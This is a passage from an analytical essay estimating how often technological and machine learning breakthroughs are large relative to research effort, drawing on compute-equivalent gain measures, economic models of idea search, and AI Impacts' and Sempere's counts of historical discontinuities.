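# How large machine learning breakthroughs are relative to the effort behind them, with base rates from AI and other fields

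## What would it mean for a breakthrough to be large relative to effort?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of following rules that a person wrote. Machine learning systems have improved for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more computation, and researchers find better ways to use that computation. The researchers' improvements vary enormously in size, from small adjustments to existing methods, which are the most common, to a few new designs that nearly everyone adopts.

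How the gains divide between the two, and how much effort each took to find, matter mostly for forecasting. Extending a past trend assumes that next year's gains will come from roughly the same process as last year's. If overlooked ideas that take little effort to find often produce very large gains, that assumption is weak, because a small team without a big budget could find the next one and surprise everyone. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the extreme version of this view, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has long advocated, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superhuman within a very short time. A sensible starting point is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a defined set of past cases.

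Investors are backing a milder form of the same bet through "neolabs", new AI companies that put long-term research ahead of products. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs that started within two years and together raised $23 billion. In Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, Ben Spector, who founded the neolab Flapping Airplanes, describes small teams with a new way of looking at a problem as "the kinds of organizations that actually win". He may well be right about the winners, but estimating a base rate also requires counting the small teams that looked at a problem in a new way and found nothing.

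### Three claims that people run together

The view that progress comes from low-effort breakthroughs combines three separate claims, and a single piece of evidence rarely bears on all of them. The first is that gains are concentrated, with a few ideas accounting for most of the progress. (The degree of concentration is usually called lumpiness.) The second is that the large ideas took little work to find. The third is that the gains were sudden enough to surprise someone watching the trend.

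Progress can be concentrated in one idea, come from an idea that took little effort, or arrive suddenly, and an imaginary battery industry shows how each can happen without the other two. Suppose one new chemistry accounts for most of a decade's rise in energy per kilogram, but two thousand chemists worked on it for eight years, and each year's batteries held a little more than the last. The gains are concentrated, but the idea took a lot of work and progress was gradual. Now suppose the largest single improvement was a glue that one technician found in a month. It added only 3%, while two hundred smaller changes, arriving steadily, tripled the energy stored. The largest idea took little effort, but it contributed little of the total gain. Or suppose one firm quietly collects hundreds of small improvements for six years, each requiring a lot of work, and then puts them all into one product.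 Outsiders see a sudden jump, although none of the ideas behind it was large or easy to develop.

A small team can produce a surprise breakthrough only if all three claims are true of the same idea. Even if a few ideas account for most progress, it could still be that only the richest laboratories can afford to find them.

Progress can come mostly from one idea and still be gradual. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of a decade's efficiency gain in language models to a single design change, and concludes that progress looks more punctuated than smooth. This is evidence that the gain was concentrated in one idea, but weaker evidence that it was sudden, because the paper also estimates that the new design gave larger efficiency gains as training budgets grew. Much of the gain therefore came in the years after the design was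 introduced.

### Measuring the gain

Training computation, or "compute", is the total arithmetic a computer performs while a system learns. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A scaling law is a formula, usually fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a system's error falls as its computation, size or data grows.

The design change was from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, connects each piece directly to the pieces before it, which also lets hardware process a whole passage at once during training.

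Since more computation improves performance fairly predictably, it can serve as a common currency for improvements of other kinds. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an improvement cuts the training computation needed to reach the same performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation in four steps:

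1. Measure the performance of a system trained with computation C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a system trained with the same C, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that the old method would need to match the improved system.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

If the old method would have needed five times the computation to get the same result, the gain is 5x. That figure applies only to the test used to measure it, so it shouldn't be taken as the size of the breakthrough overall. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a model on human examples and preferences gives a gain above 3,900x at following instructions, but none on many other language tasks.

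The size of the gain may also depend on the computation budget. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that help at any level of computation from those that help little, or even do harm, at a small scale but help substantially at a large one. For these scale-dependent improvements, Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), where the new method using computation C/f(C) matches the old method using C. If f is constant, it is the ordinary multiplier, but if it rises with C, the same idea gives a larger gain to whoever has the larger budget.

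The measured rate of progress can therefore depend on the baseline, even for the same models. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of "mixture-of-experts" Transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with budgets growing every year. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

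Researchers find out what one part of a system contributes by running an ablation, which means removing that part, or putting back its older version, and training again. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small Transformers, changing one component at a time and recording how much computation each version needed to reach a fixed error.

Ablations give a list of multipliers, so dividing credit among them requires logarithms. If a total gain G is the product of separate gains g₁, g₂ and so on, then log G is the sum of their logs, and the log share of idea i is log gᵢ / log G. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues to 2023 budgets, the move to Transformers multiplies efficiency by 352, out of a total gain of 3,360x. Its log share is 72%, compared with about 10% under plain division, because the other changes together multiply efficiency by less than ten.

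Log shares assume that gains multiply, but real gains often overlap. When the same researchers combined the improvements they had tested on small models, they got a 7.9x gain, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7x. Researchers have to choose a rule for dividing up the overlap, so a log share computed from ablations depends partly on convention.

Neither measure captures how sudden a breakthrough is. A sudden jump in some metric of progress is called a discontinuity, and its size is usually given as the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives the example of computer chess, where the performance record jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress in 2007. The definition excludes metrics that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter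 of any new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in that brand's scooters.

Measuring breakthroughs in years of trend is unreliable in machine learning because estimates of the trend are poor. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a guess that better algorithms and data improve training efficiency by around 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. A sudden tenfold gain would equal more than three years of progress at 2x a year, but only about seven months at 50x, which few people would call a discontinuity.

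*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a different difficulty, raised by Yudkowsky. He argues that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once everyone knows which quantity to plot, even if it did not look gradual beforehand. A smooth curve drawn afterwards is therefore weak evidence that nobody was surprised.

### Measuring the effort

Research effort is whatever people spend on finding improvements, including failed attempts. The simplest unit is the researcher-year, which is one person working for one year. Money is a broader measure because it also covers equipment and the higher pay of people with scarce skills. The two measures can differ widely. Flapping Airplanes presents itself as a small team, but according to Mint it raised $180 million in January 2026. An idea from such a lab might take few researcher-years and still cost a lot of money.

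The third unit is experimental computation, which needs separate treatment because the benefit of some improvements depends on scale. If an idea shows its worth only in large training runs, somebody has to pay for those runs to test it, and for runs that test ideas that turn out to be useless. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Testing an idea can therefore be expensive even when coming up with it costs almost nothing.

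Published claims that an improvement took little effort often count only part of the effort. Davidson and colleagues call the improvements they survey relatively cheap to develop because the extra training typically uses less than 1% of the computation of the original run. They state that they leave out human labour. Their figure therefore mostly measures the effort of applying a technique that somebody has already worked out. This is useful for judging who could copy the technique, but it is little help in estimating how much effort went into finding it.

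To measure a whole field rather than a single idea, economists and forecasters use the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. With returns of 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency, and with returns of 2 it quadruples it. A field that has gone from 500 cumulative researcher-years to 1,000 must add another 1,000 to double its effort again, so even if returns stay constant, each researcher-year raises efficiency by a smaller percentage than the one before.

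### An invented example

Suppose a field makes ten small tweaks, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2x, and finds one new idea worth 10x. If the gains multiply, the tweaks together give 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2x, and the total is about 62x. The idea's log share is log 10 / log 62, or 56%, so the gains are fairly concentrated in one of the eleven changes.

Suppose also that the tweaks took 20 researcher-years and the idea took 5. We can compare their gains by counting doublings of efficiency. But suppose other people had already spent 95 researcher-years looking for an idea of this kind without success.

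| What one counts | Gain | Doublings | Researcher-years | Doublings per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tweaks | 6.2x | 2.6 | 20 | 0.13 |
| The idea, successful work only | 10x | 3.3 | 5 | 0.66 |
| The idea, failed searches included | 10x | 3.3 | 100 | 0.033 |

The idea looks about five times as productive as the tweaks if we count only the successful work, but about a quarter as productive if we include the failed searches. Its gain and log share are the same in both cases, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from which effort we count.

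The bottom row counts failures for the idea but not for the tweaks, and tweaks fail too. If the field had also spent 80 researcher-years on tweaks that did nothing, both kinds of work would have taken 100 researcher-years, and the idea would come out ahead again, by about 1.3 to 1. A fair comparison has to include failures on both sides, which is hard in practice because people write up what worked, and a search that found nothing may leave little record. Historians of famous breakthroughs are especially prone to the error in the middle row, because they start with a success and count only the effort of the people who achieved it.

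The other choice that can change a base rate this much is how broadly to define the "field". The 95 failed researcher-years should count only if those people were looking for the same kind of thing, and it is usually not obvious whether they were. For the Transformer, one could count the team that designed it, everyone then working on language models, or everyone who had ever tried to improve a neural network. Powered flight raises the same problem. Around 1900, few people were working seriously on heavier-than-air machines, while balloons and airships had a busy industry, so the Wright brothers' field was much larger if it included balloons and airships.

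The field's boundary affects the measured gain as well as the effort. A wider field includes more improvements by other people, so any one idea accounts for a smaller share of the total, and a jump in a narrow measure may barely show in a broad one. A base rate is useful for forecasting only if a forecaster could have drawn the boundary before the breakthrough happened. Once a small group has succeeded, someone can always describe its work so narrowly that nobody else was doing it, which makes the field seem to have been uncrowded.

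## Why might progress become smoother as more people join a field?

People who expect smooth progress often say this is because a large group of researchers finds the easy ideas quickly and is then left with smaller ones. A simple economic model of research supports only part of this explanation.

In the model, each attempt at a new idea is a random draw from a probability distribution of how well ideas work. A draw matters only if it beats the best so far, because nobody switches to a worse method. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a model of this kind to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

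### How often a new best turns up

Suppose researchers have made n independent draws from the same distribution and are about to make one more. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new one sets a record is 1/(n + 1). This holds for any shape of distribution, as long as no two draws tie. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) relies on the same step.

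Adding up these chances gives the number of records to expect while the total goes from n draws to 2n:

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(2n) ≈ ln(2n) − ln(n) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The n cancels out, so every doubling of total draws is expected to produce about 0.69 records, however many draws came before. The expected number is 0.691 between draws 100 and 200, and 0.693 between draws 10,000 and 20,000. The later doubling takes 100 times as many draws, or about 14,400 per record instead of 145. A field should see fewer than ten records in its first 10,000 draws, including the first draw, which is automatically a record.

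These are averages, and luck matters a lot. The best of 2n draws is equally likely to fall in either half, so doubling total effort has a 50% chance of producing no record. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) also derives the chance of a record in a field whose current best is known. After K draws, the next draw's chance of setting a record is about 1/K times an exponentially distributed random number with mean one. In roughly one field in ten, that number is below 0.1, so the next draw has less than a tenth of the usual chance of beating the current best. A long period without a record after a great idea is therefore weak evidence that the field's researchers have become worse at research.

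The model also implies that the expected number of records per year is roughly this year's draws divided by all previous draws. If staffing never changes, a ten-year-old field can expect about 0.1 records in the coming year, whether it has ten researchers or ten thousand. Growth does affect the rate. If total effort grows by 7% a year, the field can expect about 0.07 records a year indefinitely, though each researcher becomes less and less likely to find one. Kortum uses this to explain why patenting stayed flat while research employment rose.

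### How large each new best is

The size of a record depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly ideas become rarer as they get better. Three tail shapes cover most of the relevant cases.

If the distribution of draws has a bounded tail, improvements have to shrink as the best draw approaches the maximum. Suppose every draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current best is 0.9, a new record can land anywhere between 0.9 and 1, so on average it covers half the remaining distance. Averaged over the possible values of the current best after n draws, a record on draw n + 1 improves on it by 1/(n + 2).

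An exponential tail has no ceiling, and the chance of a draw above x falls as e^(−θx), where a larger θ means that good ideas are rarer. The chance that a record beats the old best x by more than s is e^(−θ(x+s))/e^(−θx), which simplifies to e^(−θs). Since this doesn't depend on x, new records beat the old best by the same average amount, 1/θ, no matter how high the old best is.

A Pareto tail is the standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large cases can make up much of the total. The chance of a draw above x is x^(−β). If x is the old best, the chance that a new record is more than y times as large is therefore (xy)^(−β)/x^(−β), or y^(−β). Again x drops out, but here the ratio of new to old keeps the same distribution. With β = 2, a quarter of records are at least double the old best, and one in a hundred are at least ten times as large.

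The table compares draw 101 with draw 10,001, using an exponential tail with θ = 1 and a Pareto tail with β = 2.

| Tail | Average record, draw 101 | Average record, draw 10,001 | Average gain per draw, draw 101 | Average gain per draw, draw 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (0 to 1) | +0.0098 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 | +0.00000001 |
| Exponential | +1 | +1 | +0.0099 | +0.0001 |
| Pareto | +100% | +100% | +0.99% | +0.01% |

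The gain per draw, counting draws that don't set a record as zero, falls about a hundredfold with the exponential and Pareto tails and about ten thousandfold with the bounded one. So crowding makes each attempt less productive in all three cases, but it shrinks the jumps only when there is a ceiling. If ideas have a Pareto tail, the ten-thousandth researcher is very unlikely to find a breakthrough, but the expected size of any they do find is proportionally as large as the hundredth researcher's would have been.

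Whether jumps shrink also depends on the measure. With the exponential tail, the average best after 100 draws is about 5.2, so a typical record adds 19%. After 10,000 draws the average best is 9.8, and a record adds about 10%. The jumps stay the same size in absolute terms but slowly shrink as percentages. A bounded measure such as accuracy can do the opposite. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.5%, although the second step is only a tenth as large. Progress like this flattens out on a plot of accuracy, but its jumps stay the same size on a logarithmic plot of the error rate. Compute-equivalent gain is a ratio, so percentage steps are the ones that matter for it.

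### Many small steps or a few large ones?

If patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows at a constant percentage rate, the average patent must raise productivity by a constant percentage. Kortum chose the Pareto tail because, as he proves, only a Pareto distribution makes the percentage improvement independent of the previous best.

Jones shows another way to get steady growth. He combines Kortum's draws with a 1998 model by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which new ideas are combinations of existing ones. As Jones recounts it, Weitzman found that the number of possible combinations grows so fast that only people's capacity to work through them limits progress.

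Jones compares ideas to recipes. If each of N ingredients can be either included or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes. Each new ingredient therefore doubles the number of draws, so going from ten ingredients to eleven raises it from 1,024 to 2,048. By the earlier calculation, each doubling brings about 0.69 records. With an exponential tail, each record adds the same amount on average, so the quality of the best recipe rises in step with the number of ingredients. If that number grows by a steady percentage each year, so does the quality of the best recipe, even without a heavy tail.

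In Kortum's account, growth comes from a constant flow of records, each a sizeable proportional improvement. In Jones's, records become more and more frequent but proportionally smaller, so progress gets smoother as the field grows.

Patent counts give some evidence on which is closer to the truth. American inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's constant flow. But by 2019 the number had risen to 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. Jones also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, those unlike earlier patents but related to later ones, which rose more than twentyfold per year over about a century. He concludes that the data fit many small ideas better. This evidence is suggestive at best. Patent counts don't measure how much each patent improved on the last, and Jones acknowledges that legal changes may have altered what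 counts as a patent.

### What else could smooth a crowded field

If the tail doesn't shrink the jumps, another possible explanation is that people publish weak early versions of an idea and then improve them. New approaches often start worse than the methods they eventually replace. Suppose one begins at a quarter of the established method's performance and doubles every year, while the established method improves by 20% a year. The new approach takes about 2.7 years to catch up, and anyone plotting both curves can predict this in advance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argues for smooth progress against Yudkowsky, gives this mechanism a lot of weight.

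A large field helps make progress smoother because more people are looking for promising prototypes and have money to invest in them. But outsiders will still see a sudden jump if the early versions aren't public.

People in a crowded field also tend to pursue the ideas with the most gain for the effort first. If a thousand people know about one idea that would triple efficiency and another that would add 5%, and both take the same work, somebody will soon do the first one. The ideas left for later offer smaller gains or take more work. The economist Arthur Small and a co-author describe similar sorting in the search for useful compounds in wild species. If researchers tested species at random, one more species would be worth almost nothing. Researchers instead use scientific models to find the leads with the highest expected value, so a few leads are worth far more than the rest.

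However, sorting works only if people can tell in advance which ideas are promising. It can remove large gains that everyone can see, but a gain that nobody recognises will remain however many people work in the field. This is probably the weakest point in the argument from crowding, because the low-effort breakthrough that people worry about is by definition one that others overlooked.

Finally, a broad measure of progress averages over many parts. If a hundred equally weighted parts of a system improve independently and with similar odds, the total varies randomly by about a tenth as much as a single part does, relative to their averages. Kortum considers the extreme case of infinitely many kinds of goods, where discovery is random for each good but the economy as a whole grows without jumps.

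The size of a part also limits how much one idea can improve the whole system. If a part accounts for 1% of a system's training computation, eliminating that computation saves only 1%. This limit doesn't apply when an idea replaces the whole design, as when Transformers replaced LSTMs.

### A model with two parameters

A commenter on a written debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky suggested organising their disagreement around two factors that determine how jumpy a field is: how lumpy the available discoveries are, and how much total effort goes into finding them. For a given lumpiness, more effort makes progress smoother. But if the discoveries are lumpy enough, even an enormous effort might not make progress smooth, so whether a particular field is smooth is an empirical question.

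In the record-draw model, effort is the number of draws. With a Pareto tail, lumpiness depends on β, and a smaller β means larger jumps. A quarter of records at least double the old best when β = 2, compared with about one in a thousand when β = 10. A hundred times more effort changes neither figure, so repeated draws alone don't imply that more effort makes progress smoother. That would also require a ceiling, a thinner tail, or one of the other mechanisms above.

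The same model links lumpiness to the returns to research effort. The best of n Pareto draws grows in proportion to n^(1/β), so returns equal 1/β. Kortum reports that econometric estimates of these returns are generally below 0.1. If returns are 0.1, β is 10 and the average record improves on the last by about 11%. If returns were 1, β would be 1 and half of all records would at least double the previous best.

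High returns don't always come with large jumps. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with β = 10, and their gains multiply. Doubling the draws on every part makes each part about 7% more efficient, and the ten gains together double the system's efficiency. The system's returns are therefore 1, even though the average record improves one part by only 11%. A forecaster has to know how many separate searches are under way to infer lumpiness from returns.

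How lumpy a field's progress is may also affect how many people join it. A field with many small, profitable improvements can employ a lot of people, because ordinary competent work produces results there, while a field where the only gains left are rare and enormous will attract fewer. Crowded fields could therefore progress more smoothly than sparse ones even if adding people has no smoothing effect, and comparing the two would exaggerate the effect of crowding.

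### What the draws leave out

In practice, research attempts affect one another. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, answering one question makes researchers' guesses about neighbouring questions more precise, and the benefit is greatest when the new answer lies between two pieces of knowledge that are far apart, but not too far. Successes should therefore cluster, because researchers can use a good result to decide where to look next. Jones leaves this kind of correlation for future work, but he expects his result to hold if the correlation falls quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients.

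A discovery can also improve the whole range of ideas within reach. *Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976), whose search model Kortum built on, separates applied research, which searches a given distribution, from basic research, which shifts the distribution. A forum post, *Science is mining not foraging*, makes a similar point by comparing research to mining. Digging along a line exposes no additional rock, but in two or more dimensions the exposed surface grows as people dig, which makes room for more miners. The analogy doesn't establish how fast the surface grows in any real science. Still, if new openings keep pace with new researchers, a large field need not be more crowded than a small one.

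Kortum leaves such spillovers out of his 1994 model for simplicity, not because he thinks they are unimportant. The published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, argues that they cannot have been too strong, because otherwise patents per researcher would not have fallen.

A shift in the distribution could even make progress in a crowded field less smooth. Suppose a discovery opens a new and much better distribution, so that earlier draws no longer count. The next hundred draws should then produce about five records, as they would in a new field. A field that makes ten draws a year would need a decade for those hundred draws, while one that makes 10,000 a year would need less than four days. Real experiments take longer to set up and run, but a crowded field could still compress years of early jumps into a short burst after such a discovery.

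## How often do technologies make sudden large jumps, and how many came from cheap ideas?

Forecasters can estimate how often large jumps happen in practice by counting past ones. They can't work this out from models of search, because the answer depends on the shape of a distribution that nobody can observe directly. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is a detailed attempt at such a count. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, worked on it for about five years and made its last major update in 2020.

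### How the researchers chose and measured jumps

They started by collecting about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty, and image searches for abrupt graphs, among other places. For the cases they pursued, the researchers looked for historical data on a measure that the technology might have affected, such as how many pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to a researcher's street. The finished cases cover 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to syphilis deaths. (Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number as 37 near the start and 38 in the summary.)

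To express a jump in years, the researchers took three steps:

1. Estimate the earlier rate of progress, either as a constant amount per year or as a constant percentage per year.
2. Work out how many years at that rate would have produced the jump.
3. Subtract the years that actually passed since the previous record.

They counted a jump of more than 10 years as a discontinuity, and one of more than 100 years as a large discontinuity. A measure needed at least two earlier data points, since otherwise there was no trend to depart from. They called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from an established trend.

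The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how the size of a discontinuity is calculated. The fastest crossing by ship averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 26.06 knots in 1909, an increase of about 0.22 knots a year. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, 80 knots faster than the record. At their earlier rate, ships would have taken about 361 years to gain that much speed. About ten years had passed since the previous record, so the discontinuity was 351 years.

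This number depends heavily on the first step. If we assume instead that ships were getting faster by a constant percentage each year, the rate is about 1.3%. Ships would then have needed 111 years to become four times as fast, and the discontinuity shrinks to 101 years, which only just counts as a large jump.

How sudden a jump looks also depends on which trend an observer was watching. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of a record ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a crossing needed about 1,600 miles. By the time they could fly that far, they had also become much faster, so sixteen years of improvements showed up in the transatlantic speed record all at once. People who followed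 aviation had already seen most of that progress.

### The ten largest clear jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, or sudden jumps equal to more than 10 years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were equal to more than 100 years. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since one event can affect several measures. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity, and 15 had a large one.

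However, the researchers judged only 20 of the 88 jumps to be robust. Many of the others look large only because earlier progress was slow or the data are patchy. For example, when builders finished the spire of Beauvais Cathedral in 1569, it was only about two metres taller than the previous tallest standing structure. Those two metres count as a jump of 138 years because the record had grown so slowly over thousands of years.

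Ten events produced a robust jump worth more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. The table gives the size of each jump as AI Impacts reported it, and its size if we assume the earlier trend grew by a constant percentage. The causes listed are judgements based mainly on Grace's descriptions.

| Event | Measure | Reported jump (years) | Jump assuming percentage growth (years) | Likely main cause |
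|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,510 | 8,510 | Much larger project |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | About 400 | Much larger project |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | About 200 | Costly extension of a known idea |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | About 12 | Costly extension of a known idea |
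| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | About 60 | Much larger project |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | 101 | Known idea reaching the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | 132 | About 54 | Much larger project, with a new design theory |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | About 7,000 | New idea and a sudden rise in spending |
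| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | About 28 | Costly known idea reaching the necessary range |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | About 33 | New idea |

Five of the ten jumps of more than a century fall below 100 years if we assume percentage growth throughout. AI Impacts used straight lines in those cases because the records didn't clearly curve upwards, though it leaned towards percentage growth when a record was ambiguous. The size of the Great Eastern's jump depends on which ships we use for the trend. British warships were growing along an even steeper curve at the time, and extrapolating that curve would have made the ship only 11 to 13 years early.

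Four of the ten jumps happened mainly because someone decided to build something enormous. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy to get that range. Such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted one. The George Washington Bridge is a more mixed case, because its designers also used a new theory that allowed a much thinner deck. But it connected New York City and New Jersey, where an exceptionally long span was worth paying for.

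In four other cases, people paid to extend an existing technology across an ocean. Telegraphs already worked on land when the businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay an Atlantic cable, investing a lot of his own money and repeatedly raising more. The first working cable lasted about a month and took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Missiles, like aeroplanes, had to pass a threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can't cross the Atlantic unless it reaches roughly 7,000 knots. Grace suggests that someone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could have predicted the jump.

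Nuclear weapons needed both a new idea and a lot of money, so they were not a cheap breakthrough, even though the initial insight came from a few people. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars using it to build a bomb.

That leaves one reasonably clean example of an idea producing a jump without an enormous project. Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity with no resistance below some temperature. The highest known temperature rose slowly from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 23 kelvin in 1973, and physicists understood the standard theory to rule out anything much above 30. In 1986 two physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich found a ceramic that superconducted at about that limit. This was a fairly modest increase, but it led other researchers to try similar materials, and one of those worked at over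 90 kelvin the next year. Practical use still took much more work, because the ceramics are brittle and engineers needed many more years to make useful wire out of them.

### What the frequencies mean

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had about 0.001 of these jumps per year, or about a 1% chance of one per decade. But someone who watched a hundred such independent trends would have nearly a 10% chance each year of seeing at least one jump. So it isn't surprising that people can easily name sudden breakthroughs, even if any particular technology rarely has one.

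Large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of total progress in a trend on average, or 38% in trends with at least one such jump. Most progress came in other ways, even in measures the researchers chose because they expected jumps.

AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound because of how the technologies were chosen. If people nominate technologies because they look abrupt, more of them will turn out to be abrupt than in a random sample. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. A random sample would probably give a lower rate, but we can't tell from these data how much lower.

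The jumps were also concentrated in measures that matter less. The researchers separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to its whole purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean. They found 73 of the 88 discontinuities in sixteen trends in product features, and only two, neither of them large, in six trends in overall product performance. This fits the idea that progress is smoother where more people are trying to improve what is being measured, although six trends are very few and Grace leaves the question open.

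Some famous inventions didn't produce clear jumps. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker, but the data are poor, and two obscure earlier gins look like bigger jumps. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney's gin. Penicillin caused no jump of even 10 years in American syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had an effective but much more unpleasant drug. The two AI trends in the sample, image recognition and chess, had no jump above 10 years either.

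The faster progress that follows a jump may matter more than the jump itself. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before its jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

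### A less selected sample

Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) tries to avoid the selection problem by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. Sempere, a forecaster, read briefly about each technology and judged whether it had ever made a sudden jump. He found that 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which gives a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

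Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would qualify as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules. That would be 4 of 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. The average wait for a big jump was 88 years, measured from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. He therefore estimated that a technology that will have a jump at some point has about a 1% chance of one each year, and that a technology in general has about a 0.1% chance.

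The 24% is lower than AI Impacts' 32%, but it is more striking because Sempere didn't pick technologies for being abrupt. He compared it with the 5% that participants in an online debate about AI kept using as the chance of a big jump. One participant replied that the 5% was for a jump around the time AI reaches roughly human level, while the 24% covers a technology's whole history. A technology could easily have a one in four chance of jumping at some point and a much smaller chance of jumping at a particular moment.

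A member of the AI Impacts team also replied to Sempere. The team had already investigated eight of his fifty technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three. Excluding one technology that Sempere had marked only as a "maybe", the rate is three out of seven, or about 43%, which suggests that his guess of a third was, if anything, slightly low. But the team member also pointed out that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. "Robotics" includes many technologies, so it could well contain a jump even if jumps are rare in each of them. Sempere checked this by dividing his sample into broad and narrow categories, and found big jumps in 24% of both. With only 12 big jumps, the sample is too small to rule out a substantial difference.

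A more serious objection is that several of the 12 aren't jumps in performance. Sempere included petroleum because its use took off after about 1850, but use can rise suddenly whenever a slightly better product replaces an older one, without a jump in how well people can heat or light their homes. Other cases, such as powered flight and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA), were new capabilities with little or no earlier trend to compare them with. The MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and computing power per dollar kept improving at about the same rate when it appeared. The critic who made these objections accepted printing as a relevant jump and, more tentatively, rockets and aluminium. Counting all three gives 3 in 50, or 6%, although others could reasonably count differently.

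Spending complicates this sample too. Radar improved extremely quickly during the Second World War, when several governments were paying for parallel programmes. Commenters on Sempere's post argued for forecasting jumps in investment separately from jumps in technology, because forecasters can often see whether anyone could afford a sudden increase in spending. This seems to me a good forecasting rule, but it means neither count measures how often a cheap idea produces a jump.

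### Cheap ideas in established industries

Finding ideas that took little effort requires looking at the histories of individual technologies. Sempere's candidates include the Bessemer process for steel, the modern process for aluminium, and activated sludge for treating sewage. The usual figures for such cases are approximate and often compare the new method with something worse than what most people were using.

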